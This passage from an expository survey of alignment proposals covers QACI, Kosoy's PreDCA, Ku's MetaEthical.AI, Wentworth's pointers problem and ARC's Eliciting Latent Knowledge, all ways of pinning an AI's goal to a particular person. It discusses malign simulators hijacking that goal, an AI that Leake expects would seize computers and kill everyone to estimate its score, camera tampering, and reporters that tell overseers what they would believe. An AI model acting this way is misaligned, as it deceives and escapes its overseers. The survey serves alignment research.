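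The drawback is that each Alice knows only what is in the notes, and one bad week can ruin the chain. If each week has a 99% chance of success, a chain of 100 succeeds about 37% of the time. Leake's remedy is for Alice to send the same question to several copies of the week. If a truck hits her in one of them, the next Alice will notice the missing output and use the others. With two independent copies at every step, the chain succeeds about 99% of the time. This works for accidents that leave no answer or an obviously broken one, but a mistake in Alice's own thinking would probably occur in every copy, since they all start with the same Alice.

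The repeated questions all use the same location for q. Searching for the file again for each question would make a wrong location more likely as the chain got longer.

### Accidental and adversarial mislocation

Leake hopes that averaging will handle naive, or accidental, mislocations. Suppose the correct location has 60% of the weight, and Alice's function gives action X a score of 0.9 and action Y a score of 0.4. If the other 40% comes from stray matches that give both actions an average score of 0.5, the totals are 0.74 for X and 0.44 for Y, so the AI still chooses X. But if an adversary controls the 40% and scores X at 0 and Y at 1, the totals are 0.54 for X and 0.64 for Y, so the AI chooses Y.

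Leake and Persson scale up the answers for each question location so that a world doesn't lose weight merely because the answer was hard to find, but this scaling also makes accidents worse. Suppose Alice's computer automatically saves a backup of the random file. A decoder might locate and replace the backup while the screen still shows her the original noise, so she would write no answer. The scaling would then give full weight to whatever stray string the search accepts instead. Careful handling of the file should prevent this error, but others of the same kind would be harder to foresee.

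The main defence against adversaries is to prefer the closest match in time. Alice has only a week, so any AI that appears later and fills its surroundings with signed answers should come too late to count. This fails if somebody launches a powerful AI during the imagined week, an objection to QACI that came up earlier and that Leake lists as an unsolved problem. She and Persson also consider replacing the simple average with a bargaining rule called Rose, but haven't settled on it. A researcher known as Diffractor devised Rose to reduce what participants can gain by threatening one another. Leake also hopes that the people inside the imagined weeks will work out a decision theory that removes the problem.

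She also asks whether the many-worlds interpretation would let hostile aliens forge any string the designers could use. The count of accidental copies above was for a single history. If quantum events produced the random file, Alice's disk contains exactly q in only a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the branches. A random generator on a distant planet also produces q in 2⁻ⁿ of its branches. A longer file lowers both fractions equally, so it doesn't favour Alice's disk over the alien generator. Only the simplicity of the address, closeness in time, and the observations could still distinguish the two, and the observations help only if the aliens would find it harder to produce a copy of Wikipedia than Earth did. Leake asks for somebody who knows more physics to look into the question.

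Simulators with a reason to influence such an AI, as in the malign prior argument, would be adversaries of this sort. They would not need to forge random strings, since they could reproduce the whole setting and replace only the answer. QACI gives weight to every simple enough universe in which the strings appear, so the malign prior argument applies to it, and it contains no specific reply to that argument.

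### Can an AI work with such a definition?

Much of the outside criticism concerns computation. *To MIRI-style folk, you can't simulate the universe from the beginning* objects to definitions that find a person by running a universe forward from its initial state. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is known for mathematical work on alignment.) No computer inside the universe could hold a full simulation of it, and because many physical processes are chaotic, even a tiny error would soon make a simulation diverge from real history. The post recommends definitions that start from a limited patch of space and time that already contains the AI and its user.

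A defender of QACI replied in the comments that a future quantum computer might be big enough to simulate everything that has been able to affect us so far, because the region we can affect in future is much larger. The defender's more important reply was that the AI doesn't have to run any simulation. The defender doesn't know what a neighbour was thinking at noon yesterday, but can guess that it was more likely to concern French things than Korean ones, and the neighbour's own family than the defender's. An AI could keep improving guesses of this kind and act on them. The critic accepted that the definition doesn't break in the way the post had claimed, but still denied that any computer would ever recover the air temperature over one spot of the ocean, to five decimal places, at the moment the apple touched Newton's head.

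Score(x) has a definite value despite chaos, just as the number of primes below an enormous limit does. But chaos does affect how much the AI can use what is specific to Alice. Guesses like the one about the neighbour draw mostly on what people have in common, and experiments with digital twins suggest that individual differences are much harder to predict. If the AI could guess only what a typical conscientious researcher would write that week, it would be following a typical researcher, even though the definition referred to Alice.

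*The formal goal is a pointer* is more optimistic. It argues that a sufficiently capable AI will learn human values as it learns about the world, so the goal only has to identify them and the AI can work out how to calculate them. It concedes that QACI has many problems but denies that being uncomputable is one of them. QACI picks out a person by her position between two files, and the mathematical definition includes no test of her character. A commenter asked what would happen if that person were someone like Mao Zedong, and how an AI that didn't yet understand its goal would avoid a disastrous early mistake. The post's author was 60% confident that nearly everyone would reach almost the same values if they reasoned well enough, and agreed that choosing whose values to use would be a huge problem otherwise. The commenter would rather point to a process of public discussion than to any single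 person.

The design relies on confinement to deal with early mistakes. The AI's only goal is a high score, and Leake expects that, given the chance, it would seize the world's computers and kill everyone to estimate the score better. Its single action must therefore be its only way of affecting anything. A commenter on the dialogue objected that an AI under so many restrictions would probably have to be far more intelligent than humans to be useful, whereas a good plan would start working at modest levels of ability. Orthogonal replied to a similar comment that scoring actions instead of worlds allows a weaker system to offer something modest, such as written advice. But even a modest system would need a rough idea of what Alice would have answered, so it would have to recognize that a formula about Turing machines and random strings refers to a woman at a desk.

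### After 2023

Most of the published work on QACI dates from 2023. *the QACI alignment plan*, an index of that year's posts, came with a promise to keep it up to date. Nothing developing the formalism seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026, but the work may have continued, especially since Leake favours keeping some results private for safety reasons. *epistemic states as a potential benign prior* returns to one of the gaps, the concern that hostile hypotheses, which it calls demons, might dominate any weighting of the possible users, however many conditions the designers add. It proposes looking for a prior that doesn't rank programs at all but still favours hypotheses of limited size. Like QACI, it gives the most influence to an early version of the user, to make hijacking harder.

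## Identifying a person by their causal role in creating the AI

QACI identifies Alice through files on her computer, whereas Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA), a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy, identifies her by her role in creating the AI. Alice typed the command that started the AI, which would not exist if she had gone home early that day. Under PreDCA, the AI searches its model of the world for agents who could have prevented its existence, works out which of them is its user, infers what that person wanted before it started, and pursues those goals. As in Kripke's account of names, a causal history determines the referent, but here it is the history of the AI instead of a word.

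The designers supply no name, photograph or recording. PreDCA therefore needs a definition of an agent that applies to any hypothesis, whatever its ontology.

### Hypotheses without a viewpoint

Solomonoff's hypotheses only have to reproduce one agent's observations, so each one needs a bridge rule that connects the physical world to that agent's inputs. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, object that this gives the agent a special place in the universe. (Alexander Appel is the Diffractor who devised the Rose bargaining rule.)

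Suppose someone throws a towel over the AI's camera and every pixel goes black. The hypothesis "the laws of physics change whenever all the pixels are black" is only slightly longer than the ordinary laws, because black pixels are easy to describe in terms of the AI's inputs. The AI therefore has to seriously consider that the towel changed a constant of nature. A physicist would dismiss this, since such a law would have to single out one camera in an enormous universe. The malign-prior argument relies on the same weakness.

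Each of Kosoy and Appel's hypotheses describes the whole physical world, the output of every program, and how the two are connected, without taking a particular viewpoint. One hypothesis can use atoms and another quantum fields, but all of them share the same list of programs. A goal that refers to programs can therefore still apply when the physics is different, which is how the theory addresses ontology identification.

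An "infra-Bayesian" AI can give an event a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and it judges each policy by the worst expected result within the range. If the probability of rain is somewhere between 30% and 60%, a bet that pays 10 when it rains is worth 3 to the AI. Kosoy thinks an AI needs beliefs of this kind because it can't hold a complete model of a world that contains the AI itself.

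### When a program counts as running

To find Alice among the programs, the AI has to know which programs its world is running. Kosoy explained the test for this informally in an interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. The test compares the physical worlds that would result if a program output 0 and if it output 1. If they are completely different, the world is running the program. If they are the same, there is no reason to think it is.

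There are also cases in between. Suppose a lamp would be green with probability 0.9 if the program output 0, and with probability 0.2 if it output 1. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 on green and 0.1 on red, or 0.3 in total, so the probability that the program is running is at least 0.7.

The test works only while the AI is uncertain about the output. If it knows that 2 + 2 is 4, it can't imagine another answer without contradiction, and under the theory the sum then counts as running everywhere.

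In this sense Alice's brain runs a program, which takes in everything her senses have received and returns what she does next. If it had returned "stand up" instead of "keep typing", her chair would now be empty. Nothing in the test is specific to neurons, so it would apply equally if the AI's model described her in some other way. The AI finds itself by the same method, using its own source code. A hypothesis counts as predicting that the AI will see a red room if, under that hypothesis, the world would differ depending on what the AI's code did after seeing one.

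The theory doesn't count copies of a program. A hypothesis only determines whether the program is running with a given input. Kosoy points out that nobody can say where one copy ends and the next begins. Two servers in separate rooms may seem to run two copies, but it is less clear how many are running on one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors. Ignoring the number of copies removes one danger of averaging over instances of Alice, because an adversary gains nothing by running the same deceived Alice a million times. A simulated copy with Alice's inputs is also the same program as Alice, so a pointer to the program doesn't need to distinguish between them.

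A stranger consequence is what Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. The AI can be certain that a program is running, but never that it isn't, since a more detailed description of the world might reveal it somewhere. An AI that plans for the worst case will assume that any program it would like to prevent is running anyway, so it gains nothing by trying to prevent it. Its utility function can therefore favour more programs running but never fewer, so it must rank the destruction of the universe below any amount of suffering. Alice might well prefer an empty universe to one full of torture, and an AI that had correctly identified her would still be unable to represent that preference.

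### Measuring agency

Most running programs are not agents. To pick out those that are, Kosoy measures how well a program G pursues a utility function U. Let G* be the policy that G follows, and let U(π) be the utility that would result if G followed some other policy π. Then:

g(G|U) = −log₂ (probability that U(π) ≥ U(G*) for a random policy π)

Each extra bit of g halves the proportion of random policies that do at least as well. The measure subtracts K(U), the description length of U, to penalize contrived goals:

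score = g(G|U) − K(U)

Suppose Alice passes ten items at a market and takes or leaves each one, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies. Eight of the items are pieces of fruit, and she takes only the ripe ones. The other two are newspapers, and she takes one of them. The first candidate for U gives a point for every ripe fruit taken and every unripe fruit left. Since it ignores the newspapers, four policies, including her own, do as well as hers, and g is −log₂(4/1,024) = 8. The comparison of candidates below uses invented figures for K(U).

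| Candidate for what Alice wants | Policies that do at least as well | g | K(U) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe fruit and no unripe fruit | 4 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Exactly the choices she made, newspapers included | 1 | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Unripe fruit and no ripe fruit | 1,024 | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| Nothing in particular | 1,024 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The tailor-made function fits her behaviour better than any other, but its longer description lowers its score by more than the better fit raises it. Kosoy makes the probability of each U proportional to 2 to the power of its score, so the ripe-fruit function is 2⁵ = 32 times as probable as the tailor-made one. If these were the only candidates, the ripe-fruit function would have a probability of about 91%.

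Mindermann and Armstrong proved that what someone wants can't be inferred from behaviour alone, and Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, argues against their pessimism about inferring it. The table shows how both can be right. The formula includes the normative assumption that agents tend to be good at getting what they want, so a woman who loves unripe fruit but systematically avoids it gets a g of 0. If Alice really were like this, the measure would give the wrong preferences for her.

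The distribution of random policies also matters. If every sequence of choices is equally likely, the tailor-made function eventually scores higher than the real utility function. Suppose a program for Alice's entire brain takes 100,000 bits, while her real utility function takes 1,000 bits and explains eight choices in every ten. After n choices, the scores are n − 100,000 and 0.8n − 1,000, so the tailor-made function scores higher once n passes 495,000. Kosoy and Appel suggest drawing the random policies from a simplicity prior instead. Alice's own policy then has a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which limits g to 100,000 and keeps the tailor-made score near zero or below. But this change also lowers g for sensible functions, because a short program that works out how to maximize U is a likely policy.

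It is still unknown whether the measure can recover a single utility function. Kosoy conjectured that if an ideal agent's behaviour is optimal for two different functions, those functions must be nearly equivalent. According to a later note in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true. For agents as imperfect as people, Kosoy expects some ambiguity and thinks an arbitrary or cautious choice could probably resolve it.

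### Who could have stopped the AI

Once PreDCA can detect agents, it can define a precursor. Under a given hypothesis, an agent is a precursor of the AI if some policy available to the agent would have prevented the AI's code from ever running.

Alice meets this condition, but so do her manager, who could have cancelled the project; her twin, who could have hidden the keyboard; a cat that could have chewed through the power cable; and perhaps a distant species that could have invaded Earth long ago. The power station and the Sun don't meet it because they are not agents, so the definition avoids some of the irrelevant causes of the typed word "Alice".

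It does exclude any agent whose existence depends on what the AI chooses to do, so the AI can't build an obedient new agent and adopt it as its user.

The definition has trouble with hypotheses that are too certain. If a hypothesis already implies that Alice starts the AI, then supposing that she goes home early contradicts it, so the hypothesis can't be used to work out what would happen if she did. The AI could then fail to recognize Alice because her role was certain. Kosoy proposes also considering vaguer versions of the hypothesis that are not much longer to describe, hoping that some of them leave Alice's decision open. She lists possible major conceptual holes in the definition of precursors among PreDCA's main weaknesses, and thinks only further mathematical research can give enough confidence in the definition.

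### Choosing one user by closeness

An AI that served all its precursors would serve a large share of the people in human history, and possibly some animals. Kosoy proposes singling out the user by measuring how quickly and completely the AI and each precursor affect each other.

The measure of completeness is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable gives about another. If the AI displays one of eight symbols at random, four letters and four digits, its choice contains 3 bits. Alice can see the screen, so her observations contain all 3 bits. A colleague who can tell only whether the symbol is a letter or a digit gets 1 bit. Alice's twin in another city gets none until Alice phones her that evening.

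Influence also has to return to the AI. Alice may respond to the symbol within a couple of seconds, while the twin's response will take hours to reach the AI. To a first approximation, the user is the precursor who completes this loop soonest. The return path is harder to measure, because a camera can't detect every nerve signal in Alice's brain. Kosoy therefore suggests setting a time limit so short that only the user should be able to complete the loop, and then choosing the agent who shares the most information with the AI.

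This replaces a relation such as "is the person typing at this terminal" with one that applies in any ontology. It also rules out the colleague who dictates to Alice, at least if the colleague can't see the screen, because influence that passes through Alice takes longer. But it picks out whoever occupies the position, so if the twin sits down at the terminal on launch day, she is the user, just as she would be for an ordinary index.

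PreDCA infers the utility function of the user, Alice, from the time before the AI began to affect her, so the AI can't change its goal by persuading or drugging her later. The inference can still use what she would have done in other situations, because PreDCA treats an agent as a program, and a program determines that too. But two programs may agree about her entire past and differ about what she would have done in other situations. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests choosing between them by description complexity. This raises the worry about recordings again, because the simpler program may be a version of Alice without a memory that never affected her behaviour.

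Different hypotheses may also contain different users. Kosoy's early proposals were to put the users' utility functions on a common scale and combine them, or to choose a policy by a vote among the hypotheses, each weighted by its probability.

### Throwing out malign hypotheses

If the AI is in a simulation, the simulators are among its precursors, because they could have decided not to run it. PreDCA sorts precursors into benign, malign and irrelevant ones, and discards every hypothesis that contains a malign precursor. Humans should count as benign, and the cat as irrelevant. The classifier could use each agent's score for agency, the computing resources available to it, and a rough model of the human brain.

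Discarding a hypothesis is much stronger than penalizing it. In the invented figures for the malign-prior argument, the malign program was 536 bits shorter than the honest one and therefore had 2⁵³⁶ times its weight. That advantage has no effect if the classifier rejects the malign program, but if the classifier accepts it by mistake, that one hypothesis would determine nearly everything the AI did.

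Kosoy lists the classifier as another of her main worries, because building one requires knowledge from outside computer science and she had no concrete plan for doing it. Her remaining worry is that once the AI is confident it has identified its user, it will defer to that person only as far as the utility function it has inferred requires. If it has identified the wrong person, or inferred the wrong utility function for the right one, Alice can't count on being able to correct it. Kosoy hopes that tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning could reduce this danger.

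### Soto's objections and Kosoy's replies

Martín Soto, who summarized PreDCA for other alignment researchers, objects that its test for which programs are running actually finds the programs whose outputs the world contains information about. For example, one program might look for a contradiction in some formal system, and another for a proof that the system is consistent. If one succeeds, the other must fail. A world that runs only the first would still look different if the second had a different output, so the test counts both as running.

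This might lead the AI to detect people who aren't there. In another example, Soto imagines a program that simulates a person in a room and gives them an electric shock if a search finds a contradiction. The program outputs whether the person screamed. An ordinary search program, with nobody in it, could supply the same information. Kosoy replied that a real or simulated person involves many computations besides the single bit about the scream, such as everything they do while waiting. If those computations are missing, they don't count as running under the theory. This seems a good answer for someone as complicated as Alice, though it leaves the test inexact for small programs.

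Soto also worries about building a particular theory of computation into an AI when people are so confused about the subject. If Alice thinks two identical happy lives are better than one, a theory with no way to count copies can't represent her view. The pointer would identify her, but the framework would distort her values. The monotonicity principle causes the same kind of distortion, and Soto doubts that anyone could fix it without a theoretical breakthrough.

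His main objection is that the AI must search a vast number of hypotheses to find the true account of the world, and these may contain simulators who resemble humans in any respect the classifier checks. A model of human thinking would have to be extremely precise to exclude them all, and it could only refer to computational properties, since referring to the physical brain would reintroduce the problem of ontology identification.

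Kosoy answered that she no longer thought the classifier or the model of human thinking was necessary. Instead, any agent whose causal loop with the AI is tight enough counts as a user, and the AI discards every hypothesis that doesn't have exactly one user. Soto then suggested that simulators could tighten their own loop, for example by slowing the simulation down and reading the AI's outputs before Alice does.

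If only Alice is within the limit, the AI serves Alice. If the simulators are within it too, there are two users and the AI discards the hypothesis. The dangerous case is when the simulators are within the limit and Alice isn't. Kosoy argued that the simulators can't arrange this, because the simulation has to reproduce everything the AI sees, including Alice's responses to the AI's outputs. Soto pointed out that the AI doesn't observe Alice's brain in full detail, so the simulators might delay her reactions very slightly. Kosoy replied that she would still be within the limit.

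Kosoy worried more about a cruder simulation, in which the simulators produce Alice's visible behaviour with a program too simple to register as an agent. That would leave the simulators as the only user, and the definition might then have to accept roughly simulated agents as possible users. Alternatively, any simulation good enough to fool the AI might be an agent with goals similar to Alice's, which would solve the problem without changing the definition. Kosoy said that settling this would probably require more of the mathematics.

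Soto still doubted that any procedure could exclude so many possible attacks. Kosoy compared the task to cryptography, where some protocols resist every attack their assumptions allow, even though there are too many to list. The comparison shows that a proof covering every attack is possible in principle, but cryptographers define attackers and success precisely, while PreDCA's definitions are still informal.

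### The agreement conjecture

Kosoy has a more general reason to think PreDCA might resist malign hypotheses without a special filter. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she conjectures that two agents of the kind her theory describes will come to hold similar beliefs if they live in the same universe, start with similar priors and share most of their evidence (the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture).

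Ordinary agents can fail to agree even under these conditions. Suppose simulators want to influence a powerful AI but have no interest in Alice. An AI whose hypotheses describe only its own observations will take seriously the possibility that it is in their simulation. Alice has much less reason to think she is in one, because nobody has a motive to simulate her point of view.

If the AI and Alice both reason as physicalists, the difference disappears. The AI observes Alice closely, so simulators who want to deceive it have to simulate her too. The simulated Alice runs the same program as the real one, and Alice identifies herself by her program, so she has as much reason as the AI to think that she is in the simulation.

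If the conjecture holds, every hypothesis the AI comes to accept will contain Alice in the causal position that makes her the user, and Alice would accept it too if she reasoned as well as the AI. The AI might still be wrong about the world, but Alice would have had no better grounds to avoid the mistake, and the AI would still be acting for her.

Nobody has proved the conjecture or stated it precisely. In an early version, Kosoy suspected that the two agents might also need similar utility functions. A proof with that condition could be useless, since it would guarantee that the AI shares Alice's goals only if it already did. Kosoy hoped there might be a legitimate way around the circularity, as there is in some results about programs that reason about each other's proofs.

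It is also unclear whether Alice is an agent of the required kind, with beliefs about programs rather than about her own experiences. And her prior will differ from the one the designers choose. This difference shouldn't matter much if the AI can recover from its mistakes, because evidence will gradually correct both priors. It could matter a great deal if the AI can do something irreversible before then.

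A commenter raised the further possibility that a hostile agent might arise in the procedure that updates the hypotheses, rather than inside one of them. Kosoy answered that the AI would use an algorithm with a proof, or at least a well-supported conjecture, that it converges on the right hypothesis. PreDCA specifies what the AI should pursue, so such an algorithm would have to come from elsewhere.

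### From PreDCA to Computational Superimitation

By 2023 Kosoy had renamed the proposal Physicalist Superimitation. Superimitation means taking another agent's policy and pursuing the same goals more effectively. In the simplest version, the AI identifies all the agents in each hypothesis and looks for the user among them. If it doesn't find exactly one, it discards the hypothesis. Otherwise it infers the user's utility function. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility over the remaining hypotheses. In a refinement, the possible users bargain with one another, and the policy from the simplest version is the fallback if they can't agree.

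Without the classifier, identifying the user depends largely on the room in which the AI starts. Kosoy imagines the AI starting alone with its user, who sees everything it displays. A camera shows the AI much of what the user does. For a short time, the user has a tighter causal loop with the AI than any other agent does. The designers would have to set the threshold for agency carefully and make sure the room contains no other agents. Otherwise, Kosoy warns, they risk an AI version of *The Fly*, the film in which an insect gets into a scientist's teleportation machine with him. She leaves extending the method from one user to a group as an exercise for the reader.

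*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also discusses where to draw the boundary between Alice and her environment. Her inputs and outputs might be light on her retina and movements of her muscles, or signals at the surface of her brain or of her cortex alone. If the designers attach sensors to her muscles, the AI might learn a pointer to the sensors. In principle, the agent detector determines the boundary by selecting the sequence of computations that best qualifies as an agent, but Kosoy says she doesn't know where that boundary would be for humans. The AI could infer different values if the boundary excluded Alice's private thoughts or included her notebooks.

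Later notes in the article rename the proposal again, to Computational Superimitation, and the underlying theory to Formal Computational Realism. They also report a seemingly satisfactory solution to the monotonicity problem, which Kosoy had considered by far the biggest issue with the framework. If the solution works, it removes one of Soto's main objections.

Most of the progress she reports is in the general theory of agents, including an interpretation of quantum mechanics and new results about learning under uncertainty. The method for identifying a user remains a sketch. She plans to turn it into a rigorous model with unrealistic assumptions, then make the assumptions more realistic, and only then build something. She gives the foundations priority over the alignment proposal, and thinks the case for the general theory is much stronger than the case for using it this way.

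### MetaEthical.AI and brains that someone has already found

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI also tries to derive an AI's goal from a formal account of human minds, but it takes the location of the brains as given. Ku assumes unlimited computing power and designers who can supply a fully detailed causal model of the world and of every adult human brain. This means someone has already located the people, which is the task that takes up most of PreDCA. If the designers labeled her twin's brain as Alice's, no later step in the procedure would reveal the mistake.

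The procedure first finds a decision algorithm for each brain. The algorithm must match the brain's causal structure, compress the person's behaviour as well as possible, and interpret the person charitably, making their thinking as reasonable as the evidence allows. Ku draws here on Chalmers's account of what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. The procedure then gives the algorithm's symbols a meaning, looks for the standards people use when they decide what to value, and works out what those standards imply.

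Ku's approach differs from PreDCA, which infers Alice's goals from how well her policy serves them. The difference is smaller than it looks, because Kosoy's idea of a policy can include the computations an agent runs as well as its outward behaviour, so some of Alice's thinking may count as part of her policy. Christiano's approach simulates the whole person and lets her reflect. Ku objects that this keeps all her biases, and would rather extract her standards of reasoning and apply them correctly. A commenter preferred Christiano's approach because it assumes less about the nature of ethics.

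Even with every brain marked, Ku still has to deal with reference, because Alice's desires are about things outside her head. A commenter thought brains might be like a thermostat that closes a switch when it gets cold. Whether the thermostat is trying to warm the room depends on whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner, and you can't tell which by examining the thermostat alone.

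Ku replied that the simplest minds refer only to their own sensory states, and that people refer to outside things by reasoning about the causes of those states. If Alice wants her sister to be safe, "my sister" might mean something like "the person who caused these memories". The procedure then has to trace that description from Alice's brain through the causal model to one particular woman. Because the description starts from Alice's sense data, much as an index starts from an AI's inputs, it can distinguish her sister from a duplicate in a distant region. But Alice's mistakes also affect the description, and if some of those memories are really of the actor, it may fit nobody exactly.

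## Taking the pointer from concepts the AI has learned

An AI that can predict what Alice will write in an email, and how she will react if someone reads it aloud, must have learned something about her. Designers might be able to use what it has learned to define her, instead of using recordings, files or her role in launching the AI. They could let the AI learn its own model of the world, find whatever in that model represents Alice, and make that the P in U(w). The pointer would improve as the AI came to understand her better.

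The designers' idea of Alice, the AI's representation of her and Alice herself are three different things. This is a problem because the designers want the objective to depend on Alice herself, but they have only their idea of her. In this approach, the only connection between the two is the AI's representation, which nobody designed.

### Caring about things nobody observes

John Wentworth described this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He models a person as an ideal reasoner who maximizes expected utility according to her own model of the world. Most of the variables in that model are latent, meaning she infers them and never observes them directly. For example, Alice infers from the light reaching her eyes that her brother is in the room and that he is happy. Her utility function u depends on these latent variables. If Z stands for all of them, she acts to maximize E[u(Z)],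 the average of u over the values she thinks Z might have.

Alice can only calculate with her estimates of Z, but she cares about Z itself. She wants her brother to be happy, not just to look happy to her. Wentworth gives the example of paying someone to engrave your name on a spacecraft about to leave the solar system. If the engraver left your name off, you would probably never find out, but you would still have wanted it there.

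An AI can easily learn the wrong thing from someone with values like these. Suppose it shows Alice pictures from several possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She gives a low rank to a world where the news shows mass graves, but doesn't notice an unreported massacre in another. The AI may conclude that she wants massacres kept out of the news. It could ask her to rank its possible actions instead, but then she would have to predict their consequences herself. Her model of the world may not even have terms for them, as when a medieval farmer is asked to approve a plan involving genetic engineering. Watching her behavior doesn't show how much she cares about the happiness of people she will never affect.

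The AI will therefore make Alice's mistakes if it uses her model of the world, but if it uses its own model, the variables in her utility function may have no counterpart there. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and to define that correspondence.

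### Which of the AI's variables is Alice?

The designers' idea of Alice is itself a latent variable. They have directly observed only a face on some days, a voice on others, and many messages. In their model, one woman who continues to exist between meetings causes all these observations.

The AI's model might contain several variables that explain the same observations about Alice. One could represent whoever sends messages from her account, another whoever has her face, and a third the person the company hired in 2019. All three usually refer to the same woman, so any of them predicts the designers' observations well. Only the first refers to the wrong person if an assistant answers her email, and the second does if her twin takes her seat for an afternoon. The designers want the third, but a search for "the variable that best matches our data about Alice" may return any of them.

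Even if the designers find a variable that always tracks Alice, an objective that uses the AI's estimate of that variable rewards the AI for changing the estimate. The objective has to depend on what Alice would really conclude, including where the AI's current estimate is wrong. Defining such an objective mathematically requires some account of what the variable stands for outside the model.

A reviewer of Wentworth's post thought the problem important but not very new, since de Blanc had already asked how to translate a utility function between models. De Blanc's agent changes its own model, whereas Wentworth's problem is to translate from a person's model to an AI's. The reviewer suggested treating the person's model as a starting point rather than a finished theory. It would be a very loose description of what kinds of things exist, such as people who persist and have opinions. Every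 detailed hypothesis h would have to come with a map ι from its states to the states of the starting model. If r is the reward function on the starting model, a state s of h has value r(ι(s)).

A hypothesis about cells would then specify which cells make up a person, so the agent could care about people without knowing in advance what they are made of. The starting model would need to be flexible enough to fit many possible worlds. Otherwise, the agent would repeat AIXI-atomic's mistake of preferring a strange world that fits its terms over the real world, which doesn't.

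The reviewer also wanted the AI to adopt Alice's prior, so that relying on the AI would be rational from her point of view. But an AI that reasons from the same starting point as Alice seems unable to do better than she does. The reviewer therefore proposed giving the AI different inputs and outputs, including a computer it can program, which lets it consider hypotheses too complicated for her. Somebody would still have to find Alice's brain and extract the prior and the starting model from it.

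Another commenter argued that when a variable has no counterpart, what happens should depend on Alice rather than on a general rule. If she learned that there were no ghosts, she might decide to honour the memory of the dead instead, or she might stop worrying about them. Deferring to Alice seems right for most of her values, but it can't help with the variable that stands for Alice herself, because the AI would have to find her before it could defer to her.

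### A chain of people the AI already predicts

Christiano's 2012 construction defined a person through recordings and used none of the AI's learned concepts. By 2021 he had founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose report that year, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, relied on those concepts. It considers an AI that predicts what cameras will show after each possible sequence of actions. Some sequences would tamper with the cameras so that the footage showed happy people whatever was really happening. If the AI's prediction depends on the tampering, the AI in some sense knows about it, even though nobody watching the footage would. The report asks how to train the AI to reveal such knowledge.

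A later part of the report assumes this problem is solved, at least for clear questions about ordinary events, and uses the answers to define a utility function. With Alice as the user, the definition works roughly as follows.

1. Alice can't judge what the world should be like in a thousand years, but she can judge what happens to her in the near future. She can ask whether she is safe, and whether anyone has drugged or deceived her.
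2. She uses the answers to choose whom to trust with the next decision, from among the future people the AI is considering. Usually this will be herself a short time later, though she could choose someone wiser.
3. That person chooses the next delegate in the same way, and so on for many steps.
4. People far along the chain understand much more than Alice does now. Their opinions about the distant future define the utility of outcomes that she couldn't evaluate.

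The AI predicts these people as it would predict anyone else and chooses its actions accordingly, so it doesn't have to wait for any of them to exist.

This definition needs no theory of personal identity. If surgeons divided Alice into two people next year, the Alice of the day before could delegate to either successor, to both or to neither. The rule "whoever the last person chose" gives an answer in cases where "whoever is identical to Alice" does not. Authority passes along a chain of people who each intend to pass it on, as a name does in Kripke's account.

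Each link in the chain has to be very reliable. If each link lasts a day, fifty years of delegation takes about 18,250 links. If errors are independent, each link can fail only about once in 173,000 times for there to be a 90% chance that none of them passes authority to the wrong person.

### Why Christiano changed the definition

Christiano gave two reasons why the new version improved on the old one. The 2012 definition was meant to be precise in that its code would output the utility if it ran for long enough, but an AI capable of acquiring power might be unable to reason about such an abstract calculation. Dai had made the same objection with his hash. Christiano's lesser concern was that the definition relied on hypothetical people in a situation very unlike anything real, who might therefore reach bad or unusual conclusions.

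The new definition depends on questions that he hoped would be easy for the AI. Some are simple predictions about people, and the others are predictions about the future that any AI seeking power would have to make anyway. The people in the chain live in the real world with an AI protecting them. Ideally, they could not tell from their lives that their opinions define a utility function, whereas the woman at the 2012 terminal soon realizes that she is hypothetical.

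The questioner doubted that all the predictions would be easy, because the chain might lead to a person in a future that the AI considered very improbable, and an AI doesn't need to understand such futures to gain power. Christiano replied that he wanted the chain to pass through people very similar to those who would actually exist. He worried about very alien people because they would be harder for the AI to reason about and might behave strangely.

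Christiano also considered how to get an opinion from a distant Alice who is busy with her own life. Someone could copy her into a virtual room and explain the situation, but the copy would know she was not in the real world, which is the difficulty he was trying to avoid. He preferred to ask each person only what they wanted for their own future. If the AI could not provide it, that history would count as a failure, and the AI would choose actions leading to a different history.

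This gives later people a reason to lie. Suppose Alice learns at seventy that the AI made a serious mistake when she was forty. If she reports it, the AI will avoid the history in which it happened, and the seventy-year-old Alice who reported it will never exist, so she may prefer to say that everything is fine. Christiano acknowledged this problem and doubted that the strong form of the idea could work, although he thought many other ways of defining values had worse versions of it.

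### Translating what the AI knows

Every link in the chain depends on honest answers to questions such as "is this Alice?" and "has anyone deceived her?" In ARC's terms, a predictor forecasts what the sensors will show, and a second program, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in English. The reporter must therefore translate from the AI's ontology into ours.

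The obvious way to train a reporter to answer "Is Alice at the keyboard?" is to reward it for agreeing with people whenever they can check the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would earn this reward. A direct translator works out what the predictor's calculations imply about the world, while a human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
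|---|---|---|---|
| Alice types | Alice typing | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody is there | An empty chair | No | No |
| An intruder types while the camera plays old footage | Alice typing | No | Yes |

Only the last case separates them, and the people labelling the data would get it wrong. A simplicity prior might not favour the translator either. If the predictor is enormous and its concepts are strange, translating those concepts could take a longer program than imitating a person who watches a screen.

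In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for algorithms that would solve the problem. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Some proposals contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

### The dispute over automated ontology identification

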